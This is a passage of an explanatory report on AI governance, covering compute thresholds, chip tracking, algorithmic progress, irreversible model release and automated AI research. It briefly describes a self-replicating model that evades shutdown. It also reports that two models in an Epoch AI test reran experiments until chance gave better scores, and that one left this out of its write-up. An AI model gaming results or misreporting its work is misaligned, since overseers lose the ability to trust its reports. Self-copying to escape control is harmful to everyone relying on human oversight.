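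Howard warned that it might be impossible to undo the effects of such laws, so his argument has its own point of no return, when governments pass the wrong law. He preferred to regulate risky uses of AI, require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models so that many people could help find and counter threats. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI with free software, and licensing would hurt the community around it. He pointed out in turn that many of the people behind the licensing proposal had ties to OpenAI and Google.

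Power over AI has become concentrated since 2023, as Howard feared, but this happened because of cost, without a licensing system like the one he opposed. Howard thought an organisation could join the leaders by spending about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford. According to Kennedy, Anthropic alone has committed $1 trillion to infrastructure. The first figure is for training a model and the second is for years of building, so they are not directly comparable, but very few organisations can make commitments of the second kind. Licensing could still make the concentration harder to reverse.

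Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The events of summer 2026 don't literally contradict this, since running a model in a test is a way of using it. But if tests count as use, regulating use means regulating what developers do inside their own laboratories, which is close to the kind of control he opposed.

### What they actually disagree about

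The experts' estimates of the danger don't predict what they want done. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10 percent and works at Anthropic. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, a day after publishing a plan to keep building AI. Someone who sees a large risk may still think a careful company should lead if they expect a less careful one to do so otherwise.

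Some of the disagreements are about facts. Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether superintelligence can be made safe in a year or two or will take many years. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Amodei about whether AI must be widely adopted before it can cause serious harm. Evidence can narrow both disputes, though perhaps not as soon as Irving thinks is necessary.

Other disagreements are about politics. Krueger and Bessent could agree about what AI can do and still disagree about whether China would join a moratorium. Bengio and Amodei both want a slower pace, but Bengio does not believe companies under pressure from shareholders and rivals will slow down. Sacks and Karpf distrust the same company for different reasons, and would presumably give power to different people.

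Finally, some disagreements are about which losses people should accept. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In his view, every year of delay harms people. Howard cares most about keeping power widely spread, and Krueger cares most about human survival.

Irving and Howard both think people won't understand the most important effects of advanced AI until it exists. Irving concludes that governments should pause development now, while Howard concludes that they should not rush to regulate it. They disagree about which mistake would be harder to undo: building a dangerous system or giving a few people permanent control over a powerful one.

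## Which developments could put restraint out of reach?

Irving and Howard both fear mistakes that nobody could undo. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes through such mistakes one by one and describes how they might leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later wanted to. It makes a good case that a strict worldwide limit that rivals can check will get harder to achieve over time. The case is much weaker for liability, disclosure rules or conditions on release, which need far less.

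### A limit that rivals could check

Barnett starts from a treaty proposal he helped write. Governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold. To enforce the ban, they would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into data centres where monitors could check how they were used. They would track new chips from the factory so that none went elsewhere, and restrict research that might let someone build a dangerous model below the threshold. Each state would also let its rivals verify its compliance. People could keep using existing models, and some small or narrowly aimed training runs could continue.

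The regime concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, Barnett writes, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. During training, a developer has to push trillions of words through the model while adjusting its parameters, and only thousands of chips working together can finish that in a few months. To answer a question, the model only has to fit in the chips' memory. Inspectors can therefore look for illegal training in large buildings with large electricity supplies, but they might have to check every server room for illegal use.

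A few chips can run one copy of a model, but some of the uses people fear would take thousands of copies, or one model working on a problem for a very long time. Barnett accepts that such uses may be feasible only on large clusters, which the regime would already monitor.

The plan depends on nobody training a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which Barnett defines very broadly as one that can cause a catastrophe, can substantially help to develop a model that can, or could be modified to do either. He says that existing systems don't qualify. A month after the paper appeared, Amodei attributed much of the recent speed of AI progress to AI's help in building its successors. Barnett doesn't say how much help counts as substantial. If the help Amodei described is enough, dangerous models already exist by this definition, and the version of the plan in which everyone keeps using today's AI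 has already failed. If only a system that can do most of the research by itself would count, there may still be time.

### Fifteen pathways

Barnett lists fifteen developments, in four groups, that could make the regime harder or impossible, and rates each by how hard it would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Someone defeats the monitoring |
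| Thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including running models for longer | Training spread over many small sites; research limits fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI or supports its growth; geopolitical change | Companies gain influence; states refuse verification; states fail to deter or punish violations |

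The grades are one researcher's judgement of how permanent each development would be, not how likely it is or when it might happen, so nobody can combine them into a probability that the window will close. They also differ slightly from the text, which says that widespread proliferation of chips "might be effectively irreversible", while the table grades it as difficult.

All five of the nearly permanent developments involve information. Nobody can make researchers forget a better training method or prove that no copy of a model survives. Better methods arrive all the time and gradually reduce the room for restraint, so governments that stopped the research tomorrow would keep whatever room they still had. The loss is sudden with a dangerous model, which exists from the day someone finishes training it.

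A development that governments can reverse may still lead to one they can't. In Barnett's table, eight of the other fourteen pathways, including states refusing verification, can directly cause the development of a dangerous model. A government that turns inspectors away this year can invite them back next year, but by then somebody may have trained the model the inspectors were supposed to prevent.

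### Counting the chips

Hardware is the easiest part of AI development for governments to control. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold.

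However, a secret training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's supply they make up, so inspecting 99 percent of the supply might not prevent one. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it supplies for Google, in a single quarter. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. If 1 percent of that quarter's output went missing, the lost chips would equal 20,000 H100s, which is within the range Barnett gives for training a frontier model.

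Whoever had the missing chips would normally need to gather them in one place with power, cooling and skilled staff, which is harder to hide than the chips themselves. Hiding them would become easier if people learned to train large models across many small sites, and both frontier companies and smaller groups publish research on this. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more sites.

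Some chips are already missing from the records. Barnett cites a US criminal case from March 2026 over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Other chips go there legally. In May, the US government cleared sales of an advanced Nvidia chip to ten Chinese firms. Legal sales are recorded, but only a cooperative Chinese government could confirm where those chips are now.

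Monitoring is a separate problem. The tools for telling training from ordinary use are still prototypes and demonstrations, and they would have to withstand attacks by states. Governments that didn't trust these tools could take the cruder step of switching the chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it. Restraint would still be possible, but countries would lose the benefits of the AI they already had.

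### How fast would a threshold erode?

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given capability with less compute every year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A fixed compute threshold would become outdated much sooner at the high end of that range than at the low end.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips to train today. If the chips and the length of the training run stay the same, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would cut that number to 10. This would take about 6.3 years if efficiency tripled each year, and about 1.7 years if it grew 60-fold each year. At the faster rate, a 10,000-chip threshold could be obsolete before diplomats had agreed on the text of a treaty.

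Neither assumption is safe. Chips also improve, by about 32 times over ten years under Moore's law, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025). Adding that improvement to the slower rate shortens the 6.3 years to 4.8. Someone willing to train for four times as long would also need only a quarter of the chips.

The two ends of the range measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which used models from 2012 to 2023. It covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it left out later gains from reinforcement learning. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, a colleague of Barnett's. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each of several capability levels, fitted a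 line through the ones that had reached it with record-low compute. A weighted average of the slopes gave roughly 60 times a year, but the median was 16, and single levels ranged from 2 to almost 30,000. Scher expected 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Estimates this extreme come from comparing very few models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, warn about one pair, Grok 4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference between two companies as a month of progress would imply that compute efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

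Later work has not narrowed the range much. In Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guessed 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. Together that is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is the lowest, at about 1.6 times a year when the data and the size of the model stay fixed.

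| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10,000 chips to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | 14.7 years |
| Patel and Han, small models, pretraining | 1.9 times | 11 years |
| Ho and colleagues in 2024, pretraining | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Ho in 2026, all training | 10 times | 3 years |
| Scher, own expectation | 20 times | 2.3 years |
| Scher, headline result | 60 times | 1.7 years |

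The faster figures may not apply to a training threshold that works. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once someone has reached it. Followers know the capability is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of the large one that reached it first, a technique called distillation. A training threshold is meant to stop anyone from reaching it first, and if it succeeds, followers have nothing to copy. One reader made a similar point in reply to Scher, that the implications for governance are less dire if much of the speed comes from distillation. Rates like 60 times a year mostly describe how fast a dangerous capability would spread after the regime had failed to prevent it.

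Another reason to doubt that a constant rate would take anyone down to 10 chips is that efficiency gains may be smaller for small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain by 2023 and found that close to 90 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from methods that help more as compute increases. For very small models, all the innovations they tested gave a combined gain of only about 8-fold. So a discovery that cuts a run from 10,000 chips to 1,000 may do much less for a run that already needs only 100. Their result relies on extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude, because they could not afford large experiments, and they did not measure gains from later stages of training.

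A cap on compute might even slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest algorithmic advances historically needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Researchers who could no longer run big experiments would presumably make fewer such advances. Patel and Han's results are less encouraging for the regime's restrictions on research. A law can at least describe research into new training algorithms, but much of the progress they measured came from choosing better text, which is hard to separate from ordinary data work.

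Evidence from the autumn of 2026 favours the higher estimates. The AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for about $500,000. A gain of that size would cut the 10,000 chips in the example above to 200 in one step. A base model has only been through pretraining, so the comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning that makes models good at long tasks.

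OpenAI also published its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That figure includes the effects of both more compute and better methods. In a forum comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the gains from delayed research and unused compute arrived together. If so, the acceleration is partly a one-off. The data cover less than a year and a single company, too little to establish a new long-term rate.

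### Could a different limit last longer?

A threshold defined by loss instead of compute would not erode in the same way, because a model that predicts text too well would break the limit however many chips it took to train. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone.

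But loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shared Anthropic's figures in response and called loss an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that companies stuck at a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. It is also hard to compare models from different companies, because a model's loss depends on how its developer splits up text and what data it used, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

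The bigger difficulty for a treaty between rivals is that an inspector can count chips from outside but can measure loss only with access to the model. A limit based on loss therefore suits developers who cooperate but doesn't help find one who is hiding.

### Models that nobody can take back

The argument that AI development can't be reversed is strongest once a dangerous model exists. The parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. After thousands of people have downloaded such a file, no authority can collect the copies, and anyone with a few chips can run the model.

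Keeping the model private gives only limited protection, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves earlier versions. Even if a company deleted them all, it might be unable to prove this to a suspicious foreign government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments would at least have to monitor the developer's computer use from then on. A dangerous model that could obtain computing power and copy itself without human help would be worse. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet to stop such a model, and adds that even this might not work.

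After a model is released, as DeepSeek's R1 was, governments could still restrict a stronger successor, unless the released model could itself do the research needed to build one. People could also protect likely targets. For example, a model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as people fix them, though protecting people from biological weapons may be much harder.

### Dependence and the politics of restraint

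Even governments that could still restrain AI might find it too unpopular. As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, restraint would bring more visible losses, and investors build data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. This is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma again, and Barnett rates it as difficult, but not almost impossible, to reverse. His plan reduces the problem by leaving existing models in use. A hospital that relied on AI to read scans could keep its system and give up only future improvements.

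Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, doubts that any plan to limit frontier AI development worldwide could last. In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) distinguishes such limits from rules for how people use AI, which he considers feasible and already under way. He argues that worldwide limits face three obstacles: nobody can verify compliance, states will defect when it suits them, and too many people benefit from AI.

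Koonin develops the last of these by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A country that gave up a weapons programme did not give up better cancer diagnosis or higher crop yields. Limits on AI would set doctors, farmers and software developers against the government, and he thinks no administration could hold out against them indefinitely. Today's AI would remain available, which partly answers his argument, but the most valuable treatments may depend on models nobody has built yet, and patients would notice the lack of them. He also says that public resistance to AI in the United States is overwhelmingly about its use, not about whether the country should stay at the frontier. That fits poorly with the 2026 polls, in which most US adults thought AI was developing too fast. It is unclear whether they would still think so once a slowdown deprived them of something.

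Koonin's main evidence on self-interest is climate policy, where governments signed ambitious agreements and then missed or revised their targets. He expects the temptation to cheat to be stronger with AI because it also offers military advantages. The analogy holds only if cheating benefits the cheater. A country that secretly emits carbon gets cheap energy and shares the damage with everyone, but one that secretly built an uncontrollable AI might be its first victim. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous leaders believe AI to be.

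Koonin overstates the verification problem. He writes that nuclear inspectors have factories to visit and materials to weigh, while AI leaves no physical trace and "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". That is true of a modest model, like the 70-billion-parameter one in his example, but a training run on 100,000 chips needs a huge building and power supply, and only a few companies can afford it. Even a rented cluster belongs to a cloud company with records of its customers. He is right that an outsider who finds a data centre can't easily tell what is running inside, which is why the unfinished monitoring tools matter so much.

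Koonin describes AI below the frontier, while Barnett describes the frontier itself. Algorithmic progress gradually brings frontier capabilities within reach of the kind of developer Koonin describes. If the higher estimates of that progress are right, someone in Koonin's bedroom laboratory may be able to reproduce today's frontier capabilities within a few years, even though companies now produce them very differently.

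The two also mean different things by "impossible". According to Koonin, worldwide control of AI development was never possible, but he does think time is running out to address biological risks. AI is making it easier to design dangerous pathogens that existing checks on DNA orders might miss, and he wants governments to get AI governance right "before the window closes further".

### Which kinds of restraint are at risk?

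Barnett claims that his analysis applies to more than a complete halt. A government that wanted to slow development, or to require certain safety techniques, would also need to see what developers were training, with much the same equipment and inspectors. That is right if the government wants to be nearly certain that everyone complies. He concedes that the measures are less useful to governments that accept much less certainty, such as those that rely on legal liability or company reporting.

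Those examples cover a large part of AI governance. A court can make a company pay for harm without knowing where the world's chips are. California and New York have laws in force that require frontier developers to disclose safety information, and companies can still comply if algorithms improve faster. If such a law used a compute threshold to determine who must report, the legislature would have to update the threshold, but it wouldn't need China's consent. A government can also set conditions for releasing the next model, as long as it can enforce them against the developer and the developer has not yet published the parameters.

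Companies can accept still weaker commitments at any time. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the heads of major AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September 2026 that provides for internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. The accord isn't legally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Chip smuggling could not put such an agreement out of reach, because it requires so little.

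Some of the pathways would weaken these measures too. Liability works best against a company that can be identified and can pay damages, so it works badly against an anonymous person who has modified a downloaded model. Koonin warns that a laboratory unhappy with supervision could move abroad or publish its models. Publishing them could take an afternoon, but moving would be much harder for a company whose data centres are in the United States. American regulators will therefore have some power over such a company as long as frontier AI needs large data centres.

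One country could also restrain its own developers more strictly without a treaty. The US government could order a halt to large domestic training runs because it has legal power over the companies and their data centres there, and most of the pathways do little to prevent that for now. The usual objection is that rivals would carry on, but that concerns competition rather than the government's ability to order a halt.

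For people who think that a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, lighter rules such as reporting and liability can't replace worldwide limits, because they won't stop a foreign government's secret project. The evidence on chips and algorithms gives these people good reason to think the opportunity to set worldwide limits is shrinking. Most of the fifteen pathways make little difference to someone mainly worried about careless releases or unreported accidents.

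### No warning sign

Barnett does not give a date after which restraint will be out of reach. He admits that there are "no reliable indicators before a point of no return" and that governments may learn of a threshold only after crossing it, so he recommends acting early.

Governments can count most new chips, and researchers can roughly estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, but nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would take. Without that figure, nobody can say how many missing chips are too many, or how low a threshold would have to be. This also weakens Barnett's assurance that governments still have an opportunity if they act soon, because they can't be sure they haven't already passed the point of no return if they don't know where it is.

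## Would AI that does AI research leave too little time to govern it?

Even a government that knew exactly which models were too dangerous could act too late if AI began to improve faster than officials could respond. The main reason to expect this is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of designing and training better AI systems. It could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving their successors. The argument that this would leave too little time has four steps:

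1. AI will soon do most AI research.
2. AI progress will then become much faster.
3. Governments can't respond at that speed.
4. They therefore have to prepare their rules beforehand.

Chan, Winter and colleagues make the fullest recent case that AI that does AI research could leave too little time to govern it, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026). The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They write that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close", but they don't claim that it is already too late. They say the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would start such an explosion.

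### How much AI research can AI do?

AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, so the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision is more informative. That share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

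Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's did not improve performance.

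Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out. People would have to check all such work, which reduces the time it saves them. Epoch AI tried two newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training, but these still couldn't match the paper, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

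One technique is a small sample, but other tests support the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases, in each of which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work in November. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of general capability.

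Chan and colleagues nevertheless tentatively extrapolate that by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to complete research projects lasting months. They rely on METR's measurements of task length, which mostly cover software tasks with checkable answers. Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times what OpenAI reports from its own work and 41 times what Google reports.

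A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If task lengths in real work doubled every three to four months, as they have on METR's tests, they would reach today's extrapolated figure in 15 to 20 months. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, the delay could be much longer.

### Would automation make progress faster and faster?

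Once AI can do a researcher's job, a company can run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on a research task that takes a person a working day. They assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models.

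Those researchers would improve AI, which would make the workforce larger or better, which would improve AI again. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Chan and colleagues describe this with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. The growth rate therefore rises over time if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

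Small differences in r have large effects. The table follows Chan and colleagues in assuming that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and it covers nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement.

| Each doubling takes | Third doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% as long as the last (r about 1.4) | 2.6 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| As long as the last (r = 1) | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
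| 125% as long as the last (r about 0.7) | 7 months | 27 months | 9.7 years |

Chan and colleagues calculated the top row themselves. Seventeen months after AI starts doing all AI research, it would be advancing ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

The value of r comes from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of the fields, the 90 percent interval extends below 1, so the data don't rule out the bottom row. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on the added computing power. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, so the true value could be higher.

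The model also can't hold indefinitely. If every doubling took 76 percent as long as the one before, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits rule this out, but their headline figure still comes from a part of the curve close to where the model stops making sense.

Some of those limits are already visible. A frontier training run can take three months or more, so new runs could not produce a doubling every two weeks. Developers would have to keep improving the same model after its initial training, or make training much faster. Experiments also need chips. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to, because researchers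 can sometimes predict from small experiments what will work in large ones.

Data is less of an obstacle in mathematics and programming than in biology. A model can learn from attempts at proofs and programs that a computer checks, but in biology it may have to wait for laboratory results. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce AI that is superhuman at programming well before AI that is superhuman at biology, which would give society more time to prepare for some dangers than for others.

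### Has progress already sped up?

One sign that AI progress has sped up is that OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling faster. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, it fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times faster, because the earlier rate was so low that even an ordinary improvement would look large beside it. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable.

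Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend, and that two broad capability indexes show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written-out reasoning, and that using them well raises test scores without changing the loss. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps partly because its loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

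Loss also can't show whether AI did the research. If gw is right that the gains from delayed research arrived together, people had done most of that research.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a separate METR study that looked more directly at the cause. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help, and saw nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

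Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, still concludes from the assessment that "we are running out of time", because a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But the speed-up may be as small as 1.1, so extrapolating from it is a weak basis for a date.

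Anthropic's acceleration may also have a less alarming explanation, a change in how models are trained. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed a year later, perhaps because it was slower to adopt the same kind of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* partly supports this, since three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's acceleration was a single step and need not compound. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but it too thought that factors other than AI's help had probably mattered more in late 2025.

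### How AI can speed up research it can't do alone

Epoch AI's and METR's results are compatible because they measure different things. Epoch AI tested whether an agent could invent a method by itself. METR looked at loss, which reflects everything that went into a model, including human researchers' work and the chips the company used.

AI can also make people much faster without replacing them. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on coding and running experiments, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The project then takes 55 percent as long, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast, even if people still choose every idea and judge every result. Even if AI did that half instantly, research would only double in speed. To speed it up much more, AI would have to take over the choosing and judging, which the models in Epoch AI's test did badly.

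That test is therefore good evidence that an intelligence explosion had not begun with the models available in the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence that an explosion is years away, because Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The loss figures suggest that governments should not count on pretraining progress staying as slow as it was from 2023 to 2025, but they don't show when an explosion might begin either.

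Even a speed-up that never compounds would leave less time to govern AI. If AI advances twice as fast as before, a law that takes four years to pass will come after eight years' worth of progress at the old pace.

### What forecasters expected

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both larger training runs and better algorithms. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

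They then asked the forecasters to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, but the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 percent. The median forecaster in each group therefore still thought it unlikely that progress would triple in speed by 2029. The deadline may explain part of this, since even an acceleration in late 2028 might come too late to count. When the forecasters instead supposed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

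The two groups disagreed even more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The median expert gave each more than an 18 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5 percent. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had accelerated tenfold. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 18 participants, but the survey shows that people can agree about a speed-up in AI research and still disagree about how much it would change the world outside AI companies.

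The fourth wave of LEAP, in November and December 2025, was also about AI's effect on AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its questions around the idea of an explosion, but its summary gives no forecast of how much AI research would speed up. Its other results suggest that the typical expert didn't expect an explosion soon. The median expert thought the value of top AI companies per employee would rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, which would be a modest increase if AI were about to replace most of their researchers. The median expert also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. That is about 17 percent a year, so in an explosion lasting months, AI would have to rely on roughly the data centres that already existed. There is reason to give these forecasts less weight, because the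 same experts badly underestimated progress on a programming test in the same wave.

### What researchers fear, and which rules they would accept

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make AI's other risks worse, and 17 worried that society would adapt too slowly.

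The four-fifths figure can't be generalised to AI researchers as a whole, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme in AI safety. The interviews are more useful for understanding the participants' reasons. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 at some point expressed doubts about explosive growth. Doubting that an explosion will happen is consistent with ranking it among the worst dangers.

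Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough, such as AI's inability to recognise which original ideas are worth pursuing. Participants offered several explanations for the split: company staff see new results first, people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, and the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Participants also pointed to an academic culture that rewards criticism. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

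Since then, AI has improved at programming and mathematics about as fast as the company researchers could have hoped, but the tests of open-ended research support the academics' doubts about its judgement and originality.

The participants were split over red lines, which are limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if AI crossed them. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger. A vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to apply because programmers already use software to improve software. Participants also worried that a limit could take effect too early and block useful work, or too late to be of use. One company researcher thought AI might pass any threshold set now without much happening.

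Almost all of them favoured transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research for internal use, and only four expected public release. If companies do keep these models internal, a government that watches only the products on sale will learn about an explosion late.

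### Could governments act in time?

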